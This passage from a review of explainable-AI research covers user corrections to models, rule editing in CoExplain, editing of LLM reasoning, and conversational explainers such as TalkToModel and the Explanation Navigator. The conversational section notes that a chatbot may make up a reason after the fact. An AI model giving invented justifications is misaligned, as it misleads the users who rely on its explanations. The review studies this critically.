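loss = error on the labels + penalty for relevance given to inputs the user marked as irrelevant

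According to Teso and colleagues, this approach stopped networks from relying on such shortcuts in images of plants. But the correction can be as ambiguous as the heatmap. For example, marking a red sports car as irrelevant rules out the car, its type and its colour together. The user also has to wait for retraining to see the correction's effect. Teso and colleagues conclude that no general method yet satisfies all the principles of explanatory debugging.

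Correcting named concepts avoids the ambiguity. In a concept bottleneck model, the user can change "striped chest" from present to absent, and the model recalculates its answer for that image only. Reliable corrections can work well. In an automated test reported in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), strengthening the concepts labelled as present in each image raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, from 81.7% to 87.1%.

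People correct concepts less often and with less effect. In the bird study by Bogani and colleagues, the odds of a participant intervening were about five times higher when the model had a concept wrong, so people noticed errors. But according to the fitted statistical model, a typical participant intervened in only about 12% of the trials with wrong concepts.

Furby and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of explanation from that of correction. They had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a network that recognised concepts such as the total of the player's hand. Some players saw no concepts, some saw them, and some could also correct them with sliders. Seeing the concepts improved play (one-tailed p = .042). Players who made corrections did not do significantly better than those who had sliders but didn't use them (p = .195). That comparison is weak because only 23 of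 the 52 players with sliders used them, and those 23 were self-selected.

The study also included 12 people with expertise in dermatology. Their corrections generally made the concepts more accurate but did not improve the model's diagnoses, probably because the network weighed the concepts differently from the experts.

### Health experts and a diabetes model

Another approach is to let people correct the training data, guided by explanations. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) tested this with 70 people, including nurses and trainees, who had experience of caring for diabetes patients. Participants spent 15 minutes trying to improve a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on the records of 768 women to predict diabetes. They tried to raise its accuracy from 80% by removing variables, excluding extreme values or accepting automatic fixes. One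 group saw explanations of the data, such as its quality and unusual values, another saw explanations of the model, such as feature importance, and a third saw both.

Of the people who saw both data and model explanations, 88.8% improved the model. They significantly outperformed the other groups but found the task more demanding. The paper reports that 59.25% of people improved the model with data explanations alone and 40% with model explanations alone. These groups had 25 and 27 people respectively, but the percentages correspond to whole numbers of people only if the group sizes are swapped. It is therefore unclear which of these two groups did better, and the difference between their accuracy scores was not significant (p = .102).

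Understanding and trust did not differ between the three groups. Bhattacharya and colleagues had no group without explanations, so they cannot show that explanations helped. Participants could also retrain the model repeatedly, see its test accuracy each time and keep the best version, so some of the gains may have come from trial and error. In interviews with another 30 health experts, one reported not understanding why the accuracy had gone up.

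Control over the corrections seems to matter too. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) reports that 84% of participants who configured the data by hand improved the model, compared with 67% of those who relied on automated correction.

### Rewriting a network's rules

The closest recent successor to EluciDebug, described in *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), lets users rewrite the explanation of a neural network. The system, CoExplain, approximates a small network with a decision tree, which users can edit as a flowchart. It then converts the edited tree into a new network, which replaces the old one. Each test in the tree, such as "age at least 40", becomes a pair of artificial neurons, one for yes and one for no. To check that two tests with outputs p and q are both true, the new network computes max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1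 only when both outputs are 1.

On request, CoExplain also retrains the new network to improve the user's rules. It can either adjust just the thresholds or reorganise the whole tree, and users set how close the result must stay to their original rules.

Chen and colleagues tested this with 43 university participants and three tasks: predicting income, house prices and heart disease from four or five facts. They split the data for each task in two, trained the AI on one part, and gave participants a "guideline" rule derived from the other. Participants therefore started with a rule that conflicted with what the AI had learned. In each task, they predicted the AI's answers for 20 cases.

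| | Read the tree | Edit it alone | Edit it with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's house-price answers, with the tree in view | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| AI's accuracy on its original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the guideline kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

People who edited the tree predicted the AI much better in all three tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to active learning, since people remember what they produce themselves. A simpler explanation is that the groups were predicting different models. The editors had to predict rules they had written, while the readers had to predict an AI that contradicted the guideline they had just learned. One editor said, "I know the rule well because I created it." This helps someone who wants a predictable system, but the result does not show that editing helped anyone understand the original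 network.

Editing also moved the AI away from its original data and towards the guideline. The researchers counted this as success because they had decided which knowledge users should want the AI to follow. Outside an experiment, the user's knowledge may be wrong. In a preliminary study with 14 people, most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning over more accurate guideline rules. AI help recovered about half of the lost accuracy and cut editing time from 7.2 minutes to 3.4.

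### Editing a language model's reasoning

For large language models, *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) argues that explanations remain mostly one-way, and that users' corrections seldom change what the system does next in a way they can inspect. Several methods now try to change this by letting users edit the model's reasoning. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user rewrite a faulty step, then steers the model along the corrected path. On science and mathematics tasks, this raised the success rate of corrections by over 25% compared with methods such as pointing out the mistake in a follow-up message, and used about 40% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes).

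Researchers can also influence what a model does next by editing a description of its internal state. In *VERS* (2026), one component describes that state in words, the researchers change the description, and another component turns both versions back into numbers. The difference between them is then added to the model's state. An edit towards doubt raised the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%, compared with 6.5% after a random change of the same size. This resembles dragging a bar in EluciDebug, except that the edit only makes a result more or less likely, and researchers rather than users chose the edits.

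*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) examines whether ordinary users can make good corrections. In the study, 80 people checked a language model's solutions to four mathematical word problems. Two of the solutions were wrong. When participants found a mistake, they explained it at the step where it occurred, and the model redid the solution from there. About half the participants saw ordinary reasoning. The others saw self-contained steps with links to the earlier steps they relied on, which made the text about three times as long.

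People rated the structured steps as easier to use and more useful, but did not perform better with them. They judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for ordinary reasoning, and their feedback led to a correct solution in 36% of cases, compared with 60%. Neither difference was significant. The correction rates come from only 13 and 24 people, because more than half of the participants never correctly recognised a mistake, although the problems needed only school arithmetic.

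## Does it help to question the AI in conversation?

Conversation can make explanations social in Miller's sense, since people can ask about whatever they still don't understand. A conversational explainer answers, in dialogue, a user's questions about an AI model. It matches each question to an explanation method, runs the method on the model, and puts the result into words.

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presented an early example of a system that lets users question a model in conversation. A user might ask what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index were 10 points higher. A language model translates the question into commands that select the patients over 30, add 10 to each patient's index, and predict again. The software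 runs the commands and reports that the share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. If the user then asks how important body mass index is for this group, the system keeps the same patients and runs a feature attribution method.

The numbers come from the diabetes model, but the user gets an answer to their question only if the translator turns it into the right commands. The best translator that Slack and colleagues tested got the commands exactly right for 64–77% of questions, depending on the dataset.

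An ordinary chatbot can give a reason without running any explanation method. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a travel assistant that recommends family-friendly parks and adds that the user had mentioned a child. The user can't tell whether the child influenced the recommendation or the chatbot made up the reason afterwards. On screen, such an answer may look the same as one from a conversational explainer.

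Most health workers (73%) and a small majority of machine-learning students (54%) said they would rather use TalkToModel than a dashboard of charts. Participants in the study had to find facts about the model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient. The study did not test whether they would notice a wrong prediction.

### Loan decisions with a chatbot

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how conversation affects reliance on AI advice. In the study, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They decided alone, saw the AI's advice, and decided again. The AI was right in seven of the ten cases.

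One group got no explanations. The other four had the same five explanation methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals, which they used through a dashboard or one of three chats. The first chat was scripted, and people picked questions from a menu. The second was a variant of the first that steered people towards the features they had named as most important to their own decision. In the third, people typed questions and GPT-4 answered them by calling the explanation methods.

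| | Switched to the AI's right answer (RAIR) | Kept their own right answer (RSR) | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chat about the user's own criteria | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language-model chat | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four types of explanation made people significantly less likely to keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it, and the language-model chat was significantly worse than the dashboard. The evidence that explanations helped people accept right advice is weaker. Only the scripted chat differed from no explanation, and the overall test (p = .026) missed the researchers' threshold of .0125, which allowed for multiple tests. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .059).

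Everyone saw seven right and three wrong recommendations, so the group averages for accuracy and agreement also show how often people followed each kind. Without explanations, people followed about 76% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice. With the language-model chat, they followed about 87% and 93%, so acceptance of wrong advice rose about twice as much as acceptance of right advice. The scripted chat increased acceptance of wrong advice less, with people following about 90% of right advice and 87% of wrong advice. This resembles the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, in which people who saw only predictions had at least some sense of which were right.

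The result for the language-model chat calls for some caution. He and colleagues added this group after preregistering the study and recruited it as a follow-up. Its members took 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard group and 22 for the group without explanations. The researchers had planned for 30 minutes, so some members may have grown tired and simply agreed with the AI. Each person's RSR also rests on at most three cases, because the AI was wrong only three times.

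The chat may have encouraged reliance in another way. Some people asked for its opinion, for example whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. An answer to that question is further advice rather than an explanation.

### Did people understand the model better?

He and colleagues found that neither scripted chat produced a significant gain in understanding over the dashboard, and that the language-model chat did significantly worse on the objective measure of understanding. These results do not support the claim in their abstract that conversation led to better understanding than the dashboard.

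However, that measure partly reflects whether people thought like the AI. It compared the three features people gave as reasons for their own decision with the features that SHAP ranked highest for the AI, so someone who understood the AI perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score.

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works better than they do. The study did not measure this illusion. People who rated their understanding of the features more highly tended to keep fewer of their own right answers (a correlation of −.29), as the theory would predict. But the correlation was almost the same for the objective measure of understanding (−.30), which an illusion would not explain. People who were generally inclined to trust technology also rated their understanding more highly and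 kept fewer right answers, so this inclination may explain much of the pattern.

### Reading too much into an explanation

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, looked more directly at how people misunderstand explanations. They interviewed nine people with no machine learning training about a credit applicant who had scored 31 and needed 50. The participants saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows how one applicant's score would change if a single feature changed and the others stayed the same. The interviewers asked four questions about each explanation, but none of the explanations contained all four answers.

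People rarely noticed when an answer was missing. Seven of the nine assumed that the features changed in the counterfactual were the most important for the original score. In the invented loan case, they would have named debt, although income had lowered the applicant's score more. Four used the sign of a feature's contribution to decide which way to change it, and one of them concluded that features with negative contributions had to be increased, which in the loan case would mean borrowing more. All nine ranked the features by the shape of their ICE curves, which do not measure how much each feature contributed to the current score.

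Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", a term they adapt from software development. A leaky explanation leaves out details to keep things simple, but people need some of those details to know which conclusions they can draw. Without them, people rely on their own assumptions.

Giving people more explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes. When a dashboard showed all three explanations, some participants used one to confirm their misreading of another. They then used a plain chatbot that answered questions by running a suitable explanation method. One participant read the chatbot's answer about feature importance and still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot had given the right information but had not pointed out the earlier mistake. This was a hard test for the chatbot because participants always used it last, after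 they had already defended their interpretations twice.

### How the Explanation Navigator works

Xuan and colleagues' solution draws on research into misconceptions, which people give up more readily when a teacher both explains why the old idea is wrong and offers a better one. Suppose a user is looking at an ICE curve and asks which feature matters most. The Explanation Navigator then takes four steps:

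1. It identifies what the user wants to know, which is how the features rank for this applicant.
2. It checks whether the explanation on screen can answer the question, using a written description of each method's purpose, mechanism and limits.
3. If the explanation cannot answer it, the system tells the user why. An ICE curve changes one feature at a time, so it cannot rank the features by their effect on the current score.
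4. It runs a method that can answer the question, here feature attribution, and explains why this method is suitable.

A language model, GPT-5.1, interprets the question and writes the reply, while ordinary software calculates the explanations. The model chose a suitable tool for 83 of 100 sampled questions.

Xuan and colleagues tested the system with 316 people, who saw either feature attributions or ICE curves. One group had only the explanation and a short note about it, another chatted with a version of the system that stopped after the third step, and the third used the full Navigator. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones without the chatbot. The correct response to six of these questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

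| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and second explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curve, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Feature attribution, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

People might simply have learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. The chat groups were instructed to find out what the explanation could and could not provide, and were given suggested questions similar to those in the test. But choosing "cannot tell" indiscriminately would have lowered their scores on answerable questions. With the full Navigator, scores on these questions rose by 12.8 percentage points for feature attributions and 13.4 for ICE curves.

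The result is less clear for people who were only told the limits of an ICE curve. Their accuracy on answerable questions, inferred from the overall scores, was about 72%, compared with 76% for people given the explanation alone. This drop could mean that some people had become too ready to answer "cannot tell". However, the overall scores may contain errors, because two of the three overall scores for feature attributions do not match the scores for answerable and unanswerable questions.

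The large test also had no group with a plain chatbot, because Xuan and colleagues thought the interviews were enough evidence that it did not work. The test therefore cannot show whether a second explanation would have been enough without the statement of limits. The chat groups may also have done better partly because they spent about 16 minutes on the study instead of 10. The comparison between the two chat groups is more convincing, because they had the same instructions and spent similar amounts of time. Adding a second explanation raised recognition of unanswerable questions by 16 points for feature attributions and 26 for ICE curves.

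The Navigator detects a misunderstanding from the user's question, so it cannot help someone who misreads a chart and asks nothing, whereas a human teacher would check that they had understood. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, had a language model explain topics such as black holes and sleep to 277 people, and instructed it to check understanding with only some of them. It asked these people more checking questions than the others, but did not consistently keep track of what they had understood. The model was Llama 3.1, from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

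### Why better understanding may not reduce overreliance

The two large experiments measured different things, so their results do not conflict. In one, He and colleagues measured whether people followed advice, while in the other, Xuan and colleagues measured whether people understood an explanation and never asked them to accept or reject the AI's decision.

The interviews suggest that explanations helped so little in the loan experiment partly because participants may have misread them. But reading them correctly might not have been enough, because the explanations, like those in the used-car study, gave people no new evidence about the case. To spot a wrong prediction, people have to compare the model's reasons with something they know themselves. The chat about users' own criteria encouraged this comparison, but it did not lead to significantly more appropriate reliance than the ordinary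 scripted chat.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people a deliberately poor model of hourly bicycle rentals, which predicted, for example, higher demand in strong winds. Everyone saw charts of how each feature affected the predictions. Some could also question a language-model assistant, while others had a fixed list of questions and answers. After practising with feedback, participants made their own predictions without the assistant or the list. Their average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model.

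The assistant made no difference to how accurately people made predictions, how well they understood the model or how well they identified its errors. The study had so few participants that it could have detected only a large effect, and they made only modest use of the help available. Both groups had charts and feedback, and the researchers had warned them that the model was imperfect. These conditions and common sense about the weather probably contributed more to the participants' success than conversation did.

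Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Conversational Explanations*. They asked 60 people to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers using only explanations such as heatmaps. A third of the participants then discussed the explanations with a chatbot trained for the purpose, and their success rate rose from 46% to 67%. The rate barely changed among people who reread the material for 15 minutes (45% to 47%). The chatbot answered freely instead of running explanation methods, and reviewers judged 80–87% of a sample of its answers to be factually correct, depending on the type of question.

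Trust in the explanations also rose after these conversations, from 4.1 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. But Zhang and colleagues had chosen images for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible-looking explanations. People could therefore succeed by learning to prefer classifiers with sensible-looking explanations, but this habit would mislead them when a poor classifier produced a convincing heatmap.
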